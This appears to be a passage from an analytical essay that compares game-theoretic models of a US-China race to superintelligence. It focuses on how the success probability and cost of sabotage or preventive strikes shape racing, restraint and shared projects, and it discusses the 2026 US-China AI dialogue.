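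They compare several ways of making the promise more credible. Spending money to show good faith does not work, because an aggressive state would spend as much to avoid being attacked before it was ready. In the small model at p = 0.5, a leader that is believed gets 50 instead of 10, so it would spend up to 40 whether or not it meant to keep its word. A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise works better. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and it would lose them if it attacked. But an aggressive state with powerful AI might be able to take the chips back.

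Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. Patell and Guest think none of these measures would be enough alone, but several together might be. The more speculative options include weapons that work only in response to an attack, and systems that automatically disable important American assets after an American first strike.

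#### A formal model with an option to attack

Patell and Guest examine such promises in a game between two states. State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, while State B knows only how likely each is. State A can make a promise backed by a penalty. State B then attacks or waits. If State B waits, State A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Both kinds of State A can make and keep the promise without State B attacking only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as an aggressive state's gain from domination. With a smaller penalty, an aggressive state would make the promise, wait, and then break it. State B usually cannot tell from a promise which kind of state made it, because both kinds want to avoid an attack. The exception is when an aggressive state would rather fight at once than have an advantage it could not use.

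If the penalty is too small, State B has to rely on its initial belief about whether State A is aggressive. It attacks if the probability it assigns to aggression, multiplied by what it would then lose, exceeds the cost of war. With a loss of 100 and a cost of 10, State B attacks if that probability is above 10%.

This follows from assuming that an attack always prevents State A from gaining the advantage, so p is effectively 1. If an attack worked only half the time, State B would attack only if it thought the chance was above 20%. The game also assumes that State A is certain to succeed if nobody attacks. Both assumptions make restraint look harder to establish than it would be if the laggard's strikes were unreliable and it doubted that the project would succeed.

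Restraint may also make a shared project less likely. Suppose that at p = 0.5 the leader's promise lowers D to just below 40. The laggard no longer strikes, and its fallback improves from −35 to about −20. The leader's fallback rises from 10 to 50, so the most it would concede in a shared project drops to 10. The laggard is safer but can no longer demand much of the benefit.

### Whether sharing rewards coercion

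States have a reason to invest in sabotage if being able to sabotage a rival's project earns them a larger share of it. The small model allows a rough comparison of how much a higher p benefits the laggard with and without the chance of a deal.

| Rise in p | Gain to the laggard if no deal is possible | Gain if the two sides split the benefit of a deal equally |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to just above 0.2 | 0 | 12.5 |
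| From 0.1 to 0.5 | 15 | 27.5 |
| From 0.5 to 0.8 | 35 | 22.5 |

The objection is strongest when the ability to strike is barely credible, because it then has almost no value in use but considerable value in negotiations. When the ability is highly credible, the prospect of a deal makes further investment less attractive, because the laggard no longer needs to stop the race by threats alone.

The contest between sabotage and defence could also waste much of the value the two sides could share. Suppose a shared project is worth 60. If the laggard spends 20 on better sabotage and the leader spends 20 on better defences that cancel it out, they have used up two-thirds of that value. Other states may also learn from the example, so a leader that offers China a share because China can sabotage its project can expect Russia to ask for one.

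Fixing the shares in advance partly solves this problem. With an even split, the leader gets 30, which is more than it could get by racing at any p above 0.2. The laggard then has no reason to seek better terms by raising p further above the strike threshold, but it still needs enough ability to strike to reach the threshold, and the leader still has a reason to push p back below it.

Patell and Guest consider a version of the objection that concerns American promises of restraint. They reply that the promises are meant to protect the United States from a preventive war, and that any benefit to its adversaries is incidental. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. But they accept that being able to make binding promises could help adversaries coerce the United States into making particular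 ones, and they recommend research on limiting such promises to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty.

That limit matters because a promise not to destroy a rival removes its reason for attacking without giving it any of the profits. The rival therefore gains little by exaggerating its fears, while a state that can demand a larger share of the profits could gain much more. The objection is also weaker against Bostrom's plan, because the laggard pays for its shares. It is strongest against plans that use the threat of intervention to push reluctant states into a shared project, as some supporters of international control openly recommend.

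The leader could avoid the problem by making sabotage pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI sector more resilient and prepare to counter new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Like Mazarr's strategy, this would work much better if D is small, but then there is also less need for a shared project.

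### Talks between the United States and China

The U.S. and Chinese governments were talking about AI by the end of 2026, but not about sharing a project. In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

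The name of the talks can mislead. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese government calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a formal session that month.

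The day after the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check compliance.

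These steps could reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. If a training run failed for no obvious reason, for example, the leader could ask the laggard about it before retaliating, but it would have to decide whether to believe the answer. The steps would not give either country a stake in the other's projects or a way to stop them.

The political obstacles to going further are large. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi had said in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". This position fits the laggard's incentives in the small model, where the laggard gains most from sharing, but Xi may also have been appealing to developing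 countries. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The United States may be reluctant to join a shared AI project because it thinks sabotage is unlikely to succeed and so sees little to gain from conceding a share. It could equally be reluctant because it does not expect AI to be decisive, or because it has never considered the matter in these terms. The public record is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

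Some American statements resemble the promises of restraint that Patell and Guest discuss. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States was seeking neither the "strangulation" of China nor regime change there. He also insisted on a regional balance of power that favours the United States. The two militaries discussed crisis communication and how to avoid dangerous encounters in November, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days.

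Colby's assurance is easy to give and does not cover what a much stronger United States would do, so it probably lowers D only slightly. Storing American chips abroad as a guarantee would be a stronger signal, but the United States has instead placed new restrictions on access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries.

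## How far published models depend on these two parameters

The calculations so far come from one small model with invented numbers. Published models of an AI race use other choices and payoffs, and several leave out sabotage altogether. Leaving it out is equivalent to assuming that p is zero or that c is always too high for a strike to be worthwhile. Adding a strike to such a model shows how much its conclusion depends on that assumption.

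### Sabotage as an everyday policy

Philip Root's 2026 paper for RAND starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. When he also adds shared risks that build up, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous systems, he finds that these could lead the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

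A version with invented payoffs shows where p and c matter. Suppose each country's AI programme is worth 10 to its owner and lowers the rival's payoff by 6, and sabotage stops a programme with probability 0.5.

| What the two countries do | Payoff to one country if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 4 | 4 |
| Only this country sabotages | 6 | 3 |
| Only its rival sabotages | −1 | −1 |
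| Both sabotage | 1 | −2 |

When c is 1, each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 1 instead of 4. When c is 4, neither has a reason to sabotage. The dilemma exists only if 6p, the harm that sabotage averts on average, exceeds c. That is plausible for covert sabotage, but much less so for an attack that might lead to war.

Repeating the game would normally help countries cooperate. With c at 1, a country that cheats gets 6 once and then 1 in every later round, so cooperation can last if each country values the next round at least 40% as much as the present one. Wonder weapons could undo this cooperation. If a country values the next round 90% as much as the present one but sees a 60% chance that a breakthrough will end the contest before then and leave it with nothing, the next round is worth only 36% as much to it. That is below the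 40% threshold, so the country cheats.

Shared risk gives countries more reason to agree to build nothing, but also more reason to sabotage each other. Suppose each programme that survives also lowers each country's payoff by 8 on average through accidents. A country's own programme is then worth 2 to it, and its rival's programme lowers its payoff by 14. If both go ahead, each country gets −12, so both would gain from an agreement to build nothing. But sabotage also averts more harm, 14p instead of 6p. At p = 0.5 that is 7 instead of 3, so if c = 4, two countries that would have left each other alone now sabotage each other unless they reach that agreement.

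### Models with only racing and restraint

In *The Manhattan Trap*, two states each choose whether to develop superintelligence. Its illustrative payoffs, read in the way that fits its argument, give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. This is a Stag Hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will, so even poor verification may be enough to justify holding back.

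The payoff of 2 for racing alone is low because a racing state has to avoid three dangers: war, loss of control, and a concentration of power that could end its own democracy. p and c affect only the danger of war. The paper predicts that a rival will attack if it believes a limited strike could remove the American lead without bringing full nuclear retaliation. It cites a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict.

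According to the paper, a race could avoid a serious risk of war only if rivals did not understand what superintelligence means, could not see how far the project had advanced, or thought they could win. But even rivals who understood the danger, could see the project and expected to lose might not attack if a strike would probably fail or cost too much.

This would weaken the paper's warning about war, but might leave its case for restraint intact. Suppose victory is worth 16, failure is worth 0, and a state that races alone has an even chance each of avoiding war, keeping control, and preserving democracy. Racing alone is then worth 2. Without the danger of war, it is worth 4, still well below the 10 from mutual restraint. But if the chances of keeping control and preserving democracy were 0.9 each, racing alone would be worth about 13 without the danger of war and 6.5 with it. In that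 case, only the threat of attack keeps the situation from becoming a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The paper also gives an example in which a cautious state races anyway. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races. Sabotage could change this decision. If American sabotage had a 60% chance of stopping a Chinese project, the risk from holding back would fall to 8%. The United States would then prefer to hold back and rely on sabotage, provided that sabotage cost it less than 2% of what either disaster would.

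*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes strikes only indirectly. It models a state's decision whether to break an AI agreement, and includes destructive conflict between racing powers in a single probability of catastrophe. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to each state, a safe victory is worth 2, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. If a state that breaks the agreement has a 0.6 chance of winning the race and a 0.1 chance of catastrophe, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.08. This is more than 1, so the state breaks the agreement.

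If possible strikes add 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, the state's expected payoff from breaking the agreement falls to 0.96, and it keeps its word. If a strike instead stops the state's project half the time without starting a war, its chance of winning falls to 0.3 and its expected payoff to 0.54. The agreement holds in both cases, but the first threat works by endangering everyone, a difference that a single probability of catastrophe does not capture.

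#### When a pause serves both states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also leaves out strikes. A leader and a laggard each choose to pause, which is perfectly safe, or to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 to 1. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses. The main variable is the harm from losing control, relative to the value of a safe victory.

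When two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas imply that both race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe victory. If the harm is more than about 8.9 times the benefit, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust.

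Two changes unrelated to strikes make a pause much easier. Cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8, and doubling the uncertainty about whether the technology is possible has almost the same effect.

Strikes can also make a pause possible. Suppose losing control is as bad as a safe victory is good. Without strikes, a state's expected payoff is 0.5 if both states pause and about 0.57 if it races while its rival pauses, so a pause breaks down. If the rival would respond to racing with a strike that succeeds half the time, the expected payoff from racing falls to about 0.29, and the state prefers to pause.

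If a strike succeeds with probability p = 0.5, the threat of a strike supports the pause only when the cost of striking, c, is between 0.25 and about 0.47. Above that range, striking a racing rival is not worthwhile. Below it, a state also gains by striking a rival that has kept its promise, because the paper's pause still ends with one state winning.

The paper also describes a "subversion" case, in which a leader that is well ahead pauses while the laggard races to catch up. If the lead is large enough and losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good, the leader could stop the laggard from racing by threatening its project. The threat would need to work at least 43% of the time. The leader would probably have a better chance of carrying out such a threat than a laggard would.

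The paper argues that governments increasingly fear loss of control, citing statements by researchers, opinion polls and the creation of public AI safety institutes since 2023. This is reasonable evidence that concern has grown among researchers and the public, but it does not show whether any government puts the cost above 1.6.

### Why an AI race may lack the nuclear brake

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, has the most pessimistic of these models. Two identical states decide when to deploy AGI. Waiting allows more safety research, which raises the probability x that the system does what its makers intend. The first state to deploy pays an investment I and wins a prize V if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, both states lose L.

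The paper compares this with a nuclear first strike, where x is the chance of disarming the enemy. A state that does not attack keeps the status quo, which is worth 0. Attacking is worth xV − (1 − x)L − I. It is therefore worthwhile only if the prize is at least

(I + (1 − x)L)/x

A larger catastrophic loss L raises this minimum, so it acts as a brake.

In the AI race, the state that deploys first has the same expected payoff, but a state that waits also loses L if its rival deploys an unsafe system, so waiting is worth −(1 − x)L. This loss cancels out when a state compares deploying with waiting, so the required prize is only I/x. For prizes between the two values, a state deploys even though it expects a loss, because waiting would be worse. The paper calls this range the "suicide region". A larger L widens the range but does not deter either state from deploying.

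This result differs from the one about a pause mainly because the two models use different assumptions about the rival's behavior. In the moratorium model, both states can pause, and no catastrophe occurs if they do. In the suicide region, each state assumes that its rival will deploy if it does not, so waiting does not change the risk of catastrophe.

A sabotage option gives a waiting state some influence over that risk. If a state can sabotage its rival at cost c, with probability p of permanently stopping the deployment and leaving nobody to deploy, the expected payoff from sabotage is −(1 − p)(1 − x)L − c. When sabotage is better than waiting, deploying first is worthwhile only if the prize is at least (I + p(1 − x)L − c)/x. This threshold again depends on the catastrophic loss L, now multiplied by p.

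The next table uses I = 10 and L = 100. In the last column, p is 0.8 and c is 10.

| Chance of success or safety (x) | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed in an AI race without sabotage | Prize needed in an AI race with sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 720 |

Sabotage restores much of the restraint when AI is dangerous, but none at x = 0.9, because the risk of catastrophe is then too small to justify the cost of sabotage. At x = 0.5, sabotage makes a difference only if p is above 0.2.

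The prospect of sabotage does much less to stop a state from deploying first if losing the race means domination by the rival. The paper describes the loser as losing its sovereignty, but its formula gives the loser a payoff of 0 if the winner's AI is safe and the winner takes everything. Suppose the loser instead loses 100. At x = 0.5, a state with no sabotage option would deploy first for any prize, and so would a state whose sabotage works half the time. At p = 0.8, the state would deploy first only for a prize above 60, compared with 80 when the loser loses nothing. A state that fears domination therefore needs very reliable sabotage before waiting becomes the better choice.

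The same applies to a state that considers its rival careless, which the paper shows has an extra reason to deploy first. If the state puts its own x at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.4, deploying first lowers the expected loss from catastrophe from 60 to 40. That reduction of 20 exceeds the investment of 10, so the state deploys for any prize. If it can sabotage its rival at p = 0.8 and c = 10, it deploys only for a prize of about 47 or more. Sabotage is useful to this state because it can prevent a dangerous deployment without replacing it with another.

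A threat of sabotage could also make the race more dangerous. In the paper's model, x equals 1 − e^(−λt), where t is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research raises x. At λ = 0.2 per year, cutting research from five years to two lowers x from 0.63 to 0.33. A state that deploys early to avoid sabotage could therefore nearly double the risk of catastrophe, 1 − x, from 37% to 67%. The paper predicts a similar rush if a laggard learns from monitoring that its rival is about to deploy.

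The paper proposes remedies that do not use sabotage. One is a deposit that a state or company forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be 2L, which the paper acknowledges is impossible for a global catastrophe. Another is to share the prize. At x = 0.5 the loser would need about 45% of it. A share of 20%, the most that Bostrom suggested any one foreign country might own, would raise the required prize only from 20 to 33, whereas a planner who counted both states' losses would require 220. Someone would still have to enforce either remedy against a state that expected to win everything.

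### Attacks to prevent or to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash do not solve a game. They apply a framework of variables to three scenarios. Import AI lists four variables:

- the size and nature of the expected shift in power
- how effective different preventive strategies are
- how much those strategies cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

The second and third variables are leaders' estimates of p and c. In this framework, leaders who fear a large shift in power use force only if they also believe that it is a cost-effective way to prevent the shift and that they can act "while avoiding escalation to a general war", since such a war could be as bad as the outcome they fear. These conditions are hard to meet, which fits the finding that war is unlikely.

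Their other finding, that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, is easy to reproduce by giving the two states different values of p and c. Suppose a laggard would lose 50 from a rival's monopoly, but its strikes have p = 0.3 and c = 30. A strike saves it 15 on average and costs 30, so it does not attack. A state that already has AGI might lose only 30 if a rival caught up. If its strikes have p = 0.7 and c = 10, a strike saves it 21 on average and costs 10, so it attacks even though it has less at stake.

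The order reverses if the laggard can use a covert attack with p = 0.5 and c = 5 and the monopolist feels safe enough to tolerate competition. It also reverses if the rival catching up has nuclear weapons and would use them, which keeps c high for the monopolist. The finding therefore depends on how well nuclear deterrence survives AGI, which depends largely on what AGI can do.

The abstract of the 2025 working paper compares the chances of preventive war, while the abstract of the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares the chances of preventive attacks. An attack need not lead to war, so covert sabotage may be fairly likely even if the low estimate of the probability of war is correct.

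### The models compared

The table sets out what each model assumes and which change would reverse its conclusion.

| Model | Players and choices | Where p and c enter | Conclusion | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root's paper for RAND | The United States and China cooperate or sabotage | In the payoffs from sabotage | Both sabotage, though shared risks may lead to cooperation | Sabotage that costs more than the harm it averts |
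| *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* | Two states keep or break an agreement | Inside the probabilities of catastrophe and of winning | The agreement lasts if breaking it offers a poor chance of a safe victory | Slow detection, with no means of stopping the state that breaks it |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | Two states race or hold back | In the assumed danger of war | Both prefer mutual restraint and need only modest trust | A controllable superintelligence and no serious danger of attack |
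| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | A leader and a laggard race or pause | Nowhere, since no state can strike | A pause serves both if losing control is costly enough | A low perceived cost of losing control, or strikes so cheap that a paused rival is worth attacking |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Two identical states deploy or wait | Nowhere in the AI race | A larger catastrophe does not restrain the race | Reliable and affordable sabotage, or a large share of the prize for the loser |
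| Burdette and Demelash | States attack to prevent a monopoly on AGI or to keep one | As two of four variables | War is unlikely, but likelier to keep a monopoly than to prevent one | Cheap and effective strikes by the laggard, with a monopolist that feels secure |

### Sensitivity to p, c and the stakes

Nobody knows the true values of p and c, so the next table shows how often each outcome occurs across a range of them. It uses the small model from earlier sections, with q = 0.5 and h = 15, and weights every combination of p from 0 to 1 and c from 0 to 50 equally. The rows differ only in the stakes, D and G, which represent how much the two sides believe superintelligence would change.

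| Stakes for each side (D = G) | Leader races unopposed | Leader races and laggard strikes | Leader holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 4% | 21% |
| 100 | 50% | About 25% | About 25% |
| 200 | 25% | 60% | 15% |

These percentages are shares of the combinations, not forecasts. At stakes of 100, none of the three outcomes is robust to uncertainty about p and c. Doubling the stakes more than doubles the share with strikes and reduces the share in which the leader holds back. A belief that superintelligence would be decisive therefore makes the laggard's threat more credible and the leader less willing to give in to it.

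The result also depends on the upper limit for c. If c can be anything up to 500, which would be reasonable if many strikes carried a serious risk of nuclear war, the leader races unopposed in about 95% of the combinations at stakes of 100 and 90% at stakes of 200. Settling the cost of a strike is therefore at least as important as settling its probability of success.

Counting the combinations equally also treats p and c as independent. If c instead rises in proportion to p, because only violent strikes work well, the laggard's decision depends on their ratio. With stakes of 100, striking is worthwhile at any p if c is 40p, and at no p if c is 60p.

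#### Conclusions that flip

Whether the threat of sabotage can keep the peace depends on a strike's probability of success, p, and its cost, c. With the stakes at 100 and p at 0.8, a c of 10 supports Hendrycks and colleagues, while a c of 60 supports Mazarr's argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible. Delaney's estimate of about 25% is also sensitive to p and c.

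Root's opening result also reverses once sabotage costs more than it saves, as does the ranking of attacks in Burdette and Demelash's comparison. Their broader finding that war is unlikely is more robust, because it fails only if leaders judge force to be both effective and low-cost.

Whether to make AI infrastructure more resilient depends on which outcome one fears most. Import AI reports that Burdette and Demelash favour dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres to make attacks less attractive. In the suicide region, such protection would also remove the only restraint that sabotage could provide.

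#### Conclusions that depend more on beliefs about superintelligence

In *The Manhattan Trap*, states prefer mutual restraint even if strikes are impossible, provided they fear loss of control or concentrated power enough. The moratorium result also holds without strikes when the harm from losing control is large. In both models, p and c matter mainly in intermediate cases, where a state is worried about superintelligence but would still like to get it first.

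The claim that larger catastrophes do not restrain a race depends on a state believing that its rival will deploy if it waits and that the winner will take nearly everything. A state that rejects the first belief can wait without sabotage, and one that rejects the second has less reason to hurry. Sabotage would help a state that holds both beliefs only if the success probability p were high, as the example with domination showed.

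The effect of informing leaders about superintelligence is harder to predict. Import AI describes a dilemma in which leaders who come to believe in the power of AGI may be more willing to attack, but keeping them uninformed also seems wrong. In the models, much seems to depend on whether leaders come to fear domination, which encourages both racing and strikes, or loss of control, which discourages racing but not strikes.
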